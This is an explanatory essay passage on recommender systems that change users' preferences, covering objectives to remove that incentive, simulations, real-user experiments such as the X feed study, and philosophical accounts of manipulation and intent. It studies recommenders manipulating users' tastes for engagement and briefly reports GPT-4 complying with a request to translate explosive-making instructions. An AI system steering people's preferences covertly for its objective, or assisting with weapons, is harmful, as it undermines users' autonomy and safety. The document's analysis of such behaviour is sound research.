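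Preferences still drifted under the new objective. In this simulation, users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. Accurate recommendations changed them faster by repeatedly showing users the same topics. The method removed the extra drift caused by selecting for preference change, but could not prevent the drift caused by accurate recommendations.

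A policy that optimizes a path-specific objective would also change the reader's taste in the version of the outrage feed where she initially clicks on outrage with probability 0.5 and on ordinary stories with probability 0.4. Outrage scores higher there even with her taste held fixed, so the policy would show it.

#### What the method requires

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable because most people can think critically while being pushed in many directions. However, this could fail if the content that most interests someone also happens to radicalise her. Whether people's tastes are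 stable in this sense depends on how they respond to ordinary recommendations, and a simulation that assumes those responses cannot settle the question.

The objective is also hard to compute. It depends on what a reader would do if she had seen the outrage story but her taste had developed as though she hadn't, which no experiment can arrange. Farquhar and colleagues note that even randomised experiments cannot identify these effects once they extend beyond one time step, so the designer has to calculate them in a simulator or make further assumptions. If the simulator wrongly assumed that tastes were fixed, the calculated effect of recommendations on taste would be zero and the method would remove nothing.

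### Estimating the shift and penalising it

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, an earlier paper by Carroll and colleagues, proposes predicting how a policy would change users before deploying it. The method then subtracts a penalty for changes that depart from a set of "safe" ones. Unlike a path-specific objective, it rewards a recommender for keeping its users as they were.

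The prediction uses the neural network described earlier, which estimates a user's preferences from the record of what she saw and chose. An assumed choice model converts this estimate into the probability that she will choose each item on the next slate. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The network also has to learn from these records how preferences change over time.

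To evaluate a new policy, a program repeatedly uses the policy to select a slate, draws a simulated choice from the network's prediction, and adds both to the record. Averaging many of these simulated futures gives an estimate of how preferences would develop under the policy. A variant works backwards to estimate what people wanted before the platform's earlier policies influenced them. Without this estimate, a platform that had already pushed its users to an extreme would treat that extreme as their starting point.

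#### Measuring distance from a safe course

Carroll and colleagues use two safe courses for a user's preferences. In one, preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, they change as they would under a random recommender, which the paper calls "natural preference shifts". Ideally, this second course would show how each user's preferences would change if she could see the whole catalogue and choose freely. Nobody can collect that data, so the paper uses random slates as an approximation, since they at least aren't chosen to serve any aim.

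Let u be a user's preferences and x the item she chooses, both written as vectors, so that the product xᵀu measures how well the item suits her. The distance between the preferences a policy π induces and a safe course is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\, x_t^{\top} u_t^{\pi} - x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}} \,\big]$$

The distance measures how much better the items suit the person a reader has become than the person she would have been. In the outrage feed example, where click probability measures how well a story suits her, ten outrage stories total 5.5 for the changed reader and 1.0 for the original reader, so their distance is 4.5. Ten ordinary stories leave her unchanged, so their distance is zero.

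Let E be the total engagement under the preferences a policy induces, and E₀ and E_r the totals for the same items under her initial preferences and under those a random recommender would have induced. With weights ν₁ and ν₂ on the two distances, the penalised objective is

$$E - \nu_1 (E - E_0) - \nu_2 (E - E_r) = (1 - \nu_1 - \nu_2)\,E + \nu_1 E_0 + \nu_2 E_r$$

The penalty is therefore equivalent to a weighted sum of three scores. Carroll and colleagues give the three equal weight, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third.

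#### The simulated results

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users so that they could check its estimates against the users' true preferences. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle. All users started near 130 degrees, and their preferences tended to gather around 80 or 270 degrees, where users chose less randomly and so were easier to satisfy. With a random recommender, most users' preferences drifted towards 80 degrees. A long-horizon policy drove them to 270 degrees, where engagement could be highest, and a myopic policy pushed them the same way but less strongly.

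| Policy | Engagement (E) | By initial preferences (E₀) | By natural preferences (E_r) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon policy scored 35% worse on the sum than the myopic policy, which scored 40% worse than the penalised long-horizon policy. The penalised policy had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on the same sum used to evaluate it. The separate columns are more informative. The penalty made the long-horizon policy's items suit users' initial preferences far better, but it reduced engagement by about 30%, which a platform might not accept. Carroll and colleagues also chose a setting in which a long-horizon policy would gain by changing users' preferences, so the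 results don't indicate how often such gains arise.

Those figures come from policies trained on the simulated users themselves. A real platform would have to train and evaluate its policies on a learned model of its users. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalised policy scored 15.52 by the users' true preferences and the unpenalised one 3.36, so the penalty still worked. But the learned model overestimated the unpenalised policy's score at 7.17, more than twice its true value, and its score by natural preferences at 1.48, when the true score was −1.83. The estimates ranked the policies correctly, but a platform that approved any policy above a fixed score could have approved a harmful one.

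Half of the training data came from policies that mostly or always showed varied slates, similar to those of the random recommender. This helped the network predict natural shifts. A platform that has always personalised its feed would have little such data, so its estimates of how people's preferences would shift without personalisation could be worse.

#### How the random feed sets the standard

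A random recommender can also be a poor standard because it changes people's preferences. Suppose half the stories in the outrage feed's catalogue are outrage. A random feed would then give the reader a taste for outrage within two rounds on average. Ten outrage stories would score 5.0 and ten ordinary ones 2.4 by the preferences she developed under that feed. If a tenth of the catalogue is outrage instead, the scores are 2.7 and 3.3. Adding the other two scores with equal weight gives the following totals.

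| Share of outrage in the random feed | Ordinary throughout | Outrage throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.3 | 9.2 |
| 50% | 10.4 | 11.5 |

When half the catalogue is outrage stories, the policy that converts the reader scores higher under the penalised objective. A platform could therefore weaken the penalty by adding more outrage stories to its catalogue, without changing its recommender. Penalising only the distance from the reader's initial preferences would avoid this, but would also discourage changes she might welcome.

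Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe preference shifts will leave out some good ones. They intend a large distance from the listed shifts as a reason to investigate a policy, which seems better than treating it as proof of harm. For example, someone who learns to enjoy chess from a feed may end up with preferences far from those random videos would have produced, but a person reviewing the case can see that she wasn't harmed.

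### Which methods depend on the designer's labels

If state 1 of the outrage feed represents a change in the catalogue rather than in the user's taste, outrage stories are better than they were, and a method aimed at changes in taste should let the recommender show them. A short horizon cannot make this exception because it ignores all distant rewards, whatever produces them. For the same reason, it needs no labels. With a horizon of two rounds, the feed shows ordinary stories whether state 1 represents a change in taste or in the catalogue. In the catalogue case, it loses 1.5 clicks over ten rounds without protecting anyone's taste. Context swapping has the same limitation because it separates a learner from every later result of its actions.

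The other three methods can make the exception, but only if the designer first separates preferences from the environment. A path-specific objective makes this step explicit, because the designer must choose which variables are delicate. If the designer marks taste as delicate and the catalogue as robust, the recommender shows outrage when the variable that changes is the catalogue, and ordinary stories when it is taste. If the designer mistakes a change in taste for a change in the catalogue, the method removes none of the incentive to change taste.

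With a frozen model or an estimated shift, the designer's choice of how to describe items determines what counts as a change in preferences. Suppose the outrage stories become better written while the reader's taste stays the same. If the item descriptions include writing quality, a model of her original taste can rate the new stories higher, and the estimate of her preferences can stay the same. If the descriptions record only "outrage" or "ordinary", the frozen model will underrate the new stories, and under the estimated-shift method her extra clicks will be counted as a change in her preferences and the feed will be penalised for it.

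Some variables are hard to classify as either robust or delicate. In Farquhar and colleagues' test, a user's loyalty meant how readily she returned, and the recommender was free to increase it. She may return more often because the articles are good, or because opening the app has become a habit she would like to break. If the designer marks loyalty as robust, the recommender may increase it in either way. Marking it as delicate removes the reward for bringing readers back with better articles.

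## What studies of real users show

Whether a platform needs any of these methods depends on how people respond to recommendations. Experiments with real people can test whether exposure to an item changes what a person does next, whether she would also choose differently from an identical menu, and whether that difference lasts after the exposure stops. They can also test whether training favoured the policy because it produced that difference. There is good evidence that exposure changes behaviour, much less on whether it changes choices from identical menus or whether such changes last, and almost none on why training favoured a policy.

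Researchers also measure different outcomes. Platforms count minutes of use, political scientists ask for opinions on issues such as gun control, and marketing researchers ask for ratings out of five stars. Any of these measures can change while the preference parameter θ stays the same, as when someone gives a show four stars because the screen displayed a suggested rating of four.

### Ratings that follow a displayed prediction

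The most cited laboratory evidence concerns the predicted ratings that many sites show beside items. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) analysed responses from 206 people who watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from one to five stars. Most of them saw a made-up prediction of how much they would like it, either 1.5 or 4.5 stars. A group that saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 stars on average.

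| How the prediction appeared | Mean rating after seeing 1.5 | Mean rating after seeing 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode, before the rating | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, from a system still under development | 2.83 | 3.08 |

The difference of 0.70 stars in the top row is 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. It shrank and lost statistical significance when people were told that the system was at an early stage, so they were not simply copying any number they saw. A prediction shown after the episode had about the same effect as one shown before, even though it couldn't have changed how much people enjoyed watching. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the number probably influences people while they are working out their rating.

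In a second experiment, 197 people each watched a show they had not seen before. A real recommender predicted their ratings, but some people saw a prediction 1.5 stars higher or lower than the real one. Raised predictions led to ratings 0.52 stars higher than lowered predictions did. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings shifted by about 0.35 stars for each star added to or subtracted from the prediction. The effect varied widely between people, and a few people's ratings moved away from the displayed prediction.

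Carroll and colleagues cite the journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), as evidence that changes in displayed content can affect preferences. The experiments support a narrower claim, because a displayed number may alter the link between θ and the recorded rating without altering θ. No participant later chose between the sitcom and another show, or rated the sitcom again a week later with no number on the screen.

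The effect still matters for a recommender that trains on ratings. Suppose it predicts four stars for a show that a viewer would otherwise give three. If her rating shifts by 0.35 stars for each star of error in the prediction, she gives the show about 3.35. The system's measured error falls from 1 star to 0.65, although it has learned nothing about her taste, and her inflated rating can lead it to recommend similar shows. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) looks for a remedy in how the screen displays ratings. A new display could help if the distortion arises when people enter their ratings, but it would not undo a lasting change in taste.

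### More watching after one video

The sleep-reminder experiment by Luo and colleagues has a far larger sample, but its main outcome is time spent in the app. For a week in spring 2022, a Chinese short-video platform raised the ranking of celebrity sleep reminders between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped once a user had received one reminder. Luo and colleagues analysed 200,000 users, half of them treated. About 18% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2% of the untreated users.

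During that week, the treated group used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. The very small change in exposure still raised night use by 3.6% eight weeks later, but its effect on total use faded after about six weeks.

The treated users' recommendations also shifted toward games, anime and sport, and away from cars and books. The increases were largest in categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had learned about tastes these users already had.

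To check whether users' preferences had changed, Luo and colleagues calculated the share of recommended videos that people played. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, this share should have risen most in related categories. It rose in almost every category, with no significant relation to celebrity content, which they attribute to better recommendations within each category. That is plausible, but the two groups were recommended different videos, and a stronger appetite for short videos in general would produce the same pattern. They reply that people did not watch more live streams, which the short-video recommender does not select. This is evidence against a stronger attachment to the whole platform, but weaker evidence against a new habit of scrolling at night.

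Their evidence on which users responded most is weaker. They report that celebrity recommendations rose most among users who had previously received a moderate number of them, as their theory predicts, but none of the differences in effect between groups is statistically significant.

### One session of slanted recommendations

Political scientists have measured opinions more directly. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a purpose-built video site. The site looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations, which the researchers edited. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), describes the design of the first three experiments, which had 7,851 participants.

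Participants answered a survey. A week later, they watched an assigned video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. Some participants got recommendations that mostly shared the viewpoint of the last video they watched, while others got an equal mix of supporting and opposing views. Everyone then took a second survey. According to the University of Pennsylvania, people spent an average of 23 minutes watching.

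The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but barely changed their political attitudes. The change in viewing is not evidence of a change in taste, because the two groups were offered different videos. The survey is better evidence about opinions because both groups answered the same questions, but it did not test whether their taste in videos changed.

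Audits of YouTube's recommendations have given mixed results. As Liu and colleagues recount, Haroon and colleagues (2022) ran 100,000 automated accounts and argued that the algorithm led right-wing users to extreme content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) gave automated accounts the histories of real users and found that after an account switched to moderate videos, its recommendations soon stopped reflecting its extremist history. Brown and colleagues (2022) had real people log in to their own accounts and follow recommendations by a fixed rule. They found only a modest correlation between a person's ideology and the slant of the recommended videos, which leaned centre-right for everyone. These audits can show what a policy recommends to different users, but not whether it changes their preferences, because automated accounts have no preferences and people who click by a fixed rule aren't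 acting on theirs.

In an observational study, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) found that people who commented on moderately extreme YouTube channels were more likely to comment on more extreme ones later. Liu and colleagues point out that this design can't separate the algorithm's influence from what the commenters already wanted.

### Switching a real feed on and off

Sessions on artificial sites are short, so experiments on people's own accounts are a useful addition. Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation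 or political attitudes. Other studies on Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes, even though people's feeds contained a lot of like-minded content.

All the people in that comparison had been using an algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues also studied what happens when people start using one. In 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited active US users through the survey firm YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The main sample had 4,965 people, of whom 1,206 had been using the chronological feed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. For attitudes, positive values mean more conservative views.

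| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| View that investigating Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. The first five effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are significant. In raw figures, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

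This result is the best evidence so far that a deployed recommender changes something in its users. Everyone ranked the same list of policy areas, so the difference can't come from the options they were given. The ranking is also closer to a preference than an opinion about the war is, because that opinion depends partly on what a person believes has happened. But a feed full of posts about crime may just bring crime to mind, the kind of change in salience that Dietrich and List describe. Nobody tested whether these users would choose different posts from an identical feed.

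The effects also seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. If so, the algorithm mostly affected people who were already receptive to its content.

#### Why switching off did not reverse the effect

Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effect, and the estimate is precise enough to count against a full reversal of the effect of switching it on. The reported p-value for the combined attitudes implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, while a full reversal would have required a change of about −0.12.

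Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry partly by the accounts people follow. Among those who shared their account names, 11.7% of the people who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The researchers also used a browser extension to record what a smaller group would have seen on a chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm. These people would therefore have kept seeing many such posts after switching the algorithm off.

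The algorithm led people to change which accounts they followed, and those accounts kept exposing them to similar content. In the decision model, the list of followed accounts is an environment variable, e. Participants answered the final survey while still on their assigned feeds, and those who switched the algorithm off kept the accounts they had followed under it. The experiment therefore can't show how long the change in opinions would last without that content.

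The two groups may also differ in ways that the researchers could not measure. Most people stay on the algorithmic feed because it is the default, so those on the chronological feed had made an active choice. They were slightly older and more educated on average. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for such characteristics, but they accept that a trait such as a desire for control could affect both the choice of feed and the response to it.

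The Facebook and Instagram results fit this explanation, because Guess and colleagues also switched the algorithm off for people who were used to it. A 2018 experiment, in which people who quit Facebook became less polarised, also fits, because quitting removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm. In a similar experiment during the 2020 election, quitting reduced reported votes for Trump relative to his opponent, but the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The platforms may also differ. In 2023, X's algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did, and it favoured conservative content, which another platform's algorithm might not do.

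#### Re-ranking hostile posts

One recent result conflicts with the null findings on polarisation. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, researchers used a browser extension to rearrange people's algorithmic feeds on X. According to Gauthier and colleagues, whose own experiment left affective polarisation unchanged, the *Science* experiment changed it by moving posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre España suggests that adjusting the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while changing the amount of animosity has a measurable effect. The expert also cautions that the experiment took place at the most heated stage of the 2024 US election and measured only short-term effects.

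The experiment shows that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their opponents. But the researchers chose which posts to move, so it doesn't show what an engagement-trained policy would do.

### What short trials can miss

Most people in these experiments had used social media for years, which can hide an effect. In a variant of the outrage feed, each week of use gives a taste for outrage to 2% of the readers who don't yet have it, and nobody loses the taste. After seven weeks, 13% of new readers have acquired it, and the average chance that a new reader clicks on an outrage story has risen from 0.10 to 0.17.

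Suppose researchers run a seven-week trial on readers who have used the feed for five years. More than 99% of them already like outrage. Taking the feed away from half of them does not change their taste, and leaving it with the others converts almost nobody. The two groups look the same at the end, even though the feed had converted nearly all of them before the trial began.

The problem with a single-session trial is instead that one session has a very small effect. If a reader visits once a day, one visit converts about 0.3% of new readers and raises the average chance of a click by 0.0014. Researchers would need nearly 700,000 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there are practical limits on how small an effect an academic experiment can detect, and that their design doesn't address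 long-term exposure or especially susceptible people.

Luo and colleagues point out that the platform trains its recommender on all users' behaviour, so the treated users' clicks may also have changed the control users' feeds. The measured difference between the two groups would then understate the full effect.

Null results are still evidence against claims of large, fast effects. In the original outrage example, a single story raises the chance of a click on outrage from 0.1 to 0.6, a change that an experiment with a few hundred people could detect in one afternoon. The video experiments therefore make it unlikely that a few slanted recommendations radicalise ordinary viewers. Claims that the process takes years should include an estimate of its speed.

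In the X experiment, switching the algorithm on changed partisanship and affective polarisation by an estimated −0.004 standard deviations, and the p-value implies an upper limit of about 0.03. If the effect grew by another 0.03 every seven weeks, it would reach about 0.2 in a year. The result therefore rules out a large shift within seven weeks, but not a slower one. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

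### Whether training sought the change

None of these experiments shows that a platform selected a policy because it changed users' preferences. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable and manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The X experiment has since measured one deployed algorithm's effect on opinions, but it can't show why the algorithm had that effect.

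Ordinary engagement ranking could explain these results. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, and people who switched to the algorithm used X more. If conservative activists' posts attracted more engagement, a myopic policy would promote them, and any change in opinions would be a side effect. Elon Musk's politics may also have had an influence, but Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before he bought the platform.

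Evidence on training comes from other experiments, which don't measure preferences. The *RecoMind* trial, for instance, compared training objectives, which the political experiments did not, but it measured how much people watched.

A platform could randomly assign new users to a short-horizon or a long-horizon policy for several months, then restore their original lists of followed accounts and give everyone the same fixed feed. If the long-horizon group still clicked more on that feed, the policy would have increased its later reward by changing the users, though the change might be in habits or beliefs rather than tastes. To find out whether such gains affect which policies it chooses, the platform could repeat the test for every candidate it considers launching and check whether it would have chosen a different one without the clicks that came from changes in users.

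## From changed preferences to manipulation

Suppose a platform ran that test and found that, without the clicks that came from changes in users, it would have launched a different policy. People could still dispute whether it had manipulated anyone. The argument that it had draws on some or all of five premises:

1. The policy changed users' preferences, compared with a reference policy.
2. The change raised the recommender's objective.
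3. The platform or its training process selected the policy because of that gain.
4. Users did not know what was happening to them, or would not have endorsed it.
5. The change harmed them.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four dimensions of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. These correspond roughly to the premises about gain, selection, users' knowledge and harm. The paper does not settle on a definition of manipulation, because each dimension is hard to define precisely or measure.

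### Change and gain

A decision model can calculate how far a policy changed θ once someone has chosen the labels, the choice model and the reference policy. Carroll and colleagues say that "no recommender" could mean a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's system or no platform at all. Choosing among these can hide a moral judgement. If readers would have become more polarised on a chronological feed, a method that uses that feed as its reference will treat the same amount of polarisation as natural.

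The model is better at establishing gain. It implies that the change in the reader's taste adds 0.4 expected clicks in the three-round outrage feed. But a system with an incentive to change users may not act on it, because it may have had too little data or training to learn how. Manipulative behaviour can also occur without an incentive. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system with random initial settings could, with a tiny probability, behave exactly like a skilled manipulator.

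### Selection and intent

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents, such as a harmful recommendation made during random exploration. They add that attributing intent to a system does not excuse its designers.

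*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a more exact test of intention. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it, too, was guaranteed to cause that outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would no longer want to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still want to start it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

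On the outrage feed, showing outrage for three rounds earns 1.3 clicks. Showing an ordinary story first and outrage afterwards earns 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 1.1. If the reader were sure to acquire a taste for outrage after the first round whatever she saw, this second plan would earn 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.6, more than the 1.3 from showing outrage throughout. A recommender that plans over three rounds and shows outrage from the start therefore intends to change her taste.

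A recommender with a one-round horizon can't intend to change a reader's taste. Ward and colleagues prove that intention requires the same kind of causal path as an instrumental control incentive, and no such path exists here because the reader's later taste has no effect on the current click. If the recommender does change her taste, the change is a side effect.

The full definition of intention also covers cases where an agent has several reasons for acting, none of them sufficient alone. For example, suppose a reader starts with a 0.5 chance of clicking on outrage and a 0.4 chance of clicking on ordinary stories, and one outrage story raises the 0.5 to 0.6. If the reward is the chance of a click, showing outrage throughout scores 1.7 over three rounds, while showing an ordinary story and then outrage scores 1.5. If the change in taste were guaranteed, the second plan would score 1.6. If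 the first-round score of 0.5 were guaranteed as well, it would score 1.7, matching the first. Changing the reader's taste is therefore one of the recommender's two reasons for showing outrage throughout, so the change counts as intended. The same recommender does not meet the counterfactual definition of exploited user tampering.

A platform can also select a policy because the policy changes users, even if the platform does not intend the change. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to kill his uncle when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian. The pedestrian is his uncle, but Louis does not know this, so he does not intend to kill the pedestrian. A company that keeps whichever ranker got the most clicks over a month may be in a similar position. If it has never considered that this ranker may have changed readers' preferences, it intends only the clicks.

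#### Testing for intent

Nobody can read a recommender's reasons directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, which is to guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. A trained recommender may not be able to adapt, so the natural way to apply the test to a feed is to repeat the training in a simulator where readers acquire a taste for outrage after the first round, whatever they are shown. If the new policy opens with an ordinary story, the old one opened with outrage in order to change the reader. Trying the old policy on readers who already like outrage would not be enough, because they click on outrage and the policy would show it to them whatever its reasons had been.

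The behavioural test provably agrees with the definition only for an agent that responds optimally to every such intervention and departs from its alternatives only when doing so earns a strictly higher reward. The tester and the agent also need the same causal model. When Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, it complied. When the user added that he already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. The added sentence may have revealed what the text was, or led the model to give more weight to harmlessness, so it would be naive to conclude from the test that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. A simulated feed could mislead a tester in the same way if the intervention that sets readers' tastes also affects, say, how often they return.

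Some philosophers think manipulation requires less than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised 2026), Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim to get someone to do what you want and be reckless about how you do it. The company that keeps the winning ranker could meet that condition, at least if it had reason to suspect where the clicks came from.

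### What users know

On an influential view, manipulation differs from other kinds of influence in being hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". They think it can cost people money but harms their autonomy more deeply.

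Decision models of recommendation have no variable for what a user understands about the recommender. A modeller could add one, but would have to decide which facts matter. The reader of the outrage feed may know that an algorithm picks her stories to get clicks, without knowing that the next story will change what she likes. Her knowledge is also hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues note that users may be wrong about how a system works, that its designers may not fully understand it either, and that asking people whether a system changed them may prompt them to say yes.

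Definitions also differ on what must be hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of language models, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. If a feed's operator disclosed that it maximised time in the app, the objective would not be hidden, so the feed might fall outside this definition even though its users would still not notice how it influenced them.

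Requiring covertness also excludes some familiar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples of manipulation that are hard for the target to miss. Carroll and colleagues would classify these differently, because they say that someone who knows about an influence and doesn't assent to it is being coerced. But they also cite a definition of coercion as leaving a person only one acceptable choice. By that definition, an app that sends ten notifications a night doesn't coerce its user, because she is free to ignore them, and it doesn't persuade her either. It seems better to treat covertness as evidence of manipulation than as a requirement. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) similarly calls covertness a good proxy that can sometimes backfire.

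### Mistakes as the mark of manipulation

In a 1996 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Robert Noggle described manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something of little relevance. A feed that made a reader furious about a trivial remark would produce a faulty emotion, even if everything it showed were true.

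This theory does not easily account for nagging, which need not cause any false belief or unsuitable emotion. Noggle's later version, presented in a 2025 book and in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026), defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and counts giving in against one's own better judgement as a mistake. A user who opens an app at the tenth notification, while thinking that she should be asleep, makes this kind of mistake.

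To apply either version to induced preference change, we would have to know whether the new preference is faulty. We can't determine this from a decision model, because the model has no correct value for θ. The theory also brings back the question of intent, because Noggle's definition, as Werner (2024) describes it in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, requires that the manipulator influence the other person's attitudes intentionally.

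### Preferences about one's own preferences

We could ask what the user thinks of a new preference instead of whether it is correct. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that only her "meta-preferences", her preferences about her own preferences, can separate welcome changes from manipulative ones. With a guilty pleasure, for example, someone may enjoy a film but wish she didn't. Meta-preferences can also be about future tastes. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out.

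A recommender could fail such a person by leaving his preferences unchanged. Ashton and Franklin call the reasoning behind the penalty that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 promising but its execution lacking, because distance from a random feed does not show whether the user welcomes a change.

People also care about what changes their preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues called these attitudes "preference-change preferences" in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022). Someone may be happy to acquire a taste for opera by going with a friend, but object to acquiring the same taste because a company found it profitable. Ashton and Franklin therefore propose asking for consent. If a recommender could predict how an item would change a user, it could warn her first, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. They do not think manipulation has to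 be hidden, so the recommender would also need her permission.

A dynamic-reward MDP can express part of this, but a user's meta-preferences may change too. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could target those first and then "legitimately" change the rest. On the outrage feed, the recommender could start by showing columns that praise anger as a civic virtue, and ask for consent once the reader agreed with them. Ashton and Franklin regard meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary preferences, which would make this harder, but they leave open how much harder.

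Someone also has to ask people for their consent. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and have its recommender take the answer into account. They point out that a platform that profits from that time has a conflict of interest, and that acting on some meta-preferences might be unethical.

### Harm

Carroll and colleagues cite a definition on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. To apply this definition in a model, someone must first choose a reference policy for comparison and decide which preferences to use in judging the outcome. For the outrage feed, using the reader's earlier preferences leads to the opposite conclusion from using her later ones. Lost sleep and quarrels with her family might settle whether the feed harmed her, but a model of clicks doesn't include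 them.

Most philosophers don't think influence has to be harmful to count as manipulation. A person can object to being managed even for her own good. Nudges, for example, are small changes in presentation that steer people towards better choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that showing that people benefit from nudges doesn't by itself settle the debate about them.

### Five hard cases

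The table applies the premises to five cases. The clickbait and the button have a "no" in the "selected" column because there was no change in taste to select for.

| Case | Taste changed? | Selected for that change? | Hidden or unwelcome? | Harmful? | Manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher's reading list | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Clickbait | No | No | Yes | Slightly | Yes |
| A misleading button | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
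| A random feed that radicalises | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A welcome change made covertly | Yes | Yes | Hidden but welcome | No | Depends on the method |

A teacher assigns ten novels so that her pupils will come to enjoy long books, and tells them this is her aim. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, a reinforcement learning system that orders maths exercises. The system has an incentive to change what students believe, and has to act on that incentive to be useful. Carroll and colleagues also mention proposals to classify all intentional influence as manipulative, which would cover both the teacher and the system. The teacher would manipulate her pupils if she got the same result by falsely telling them that the novels were in the exam.

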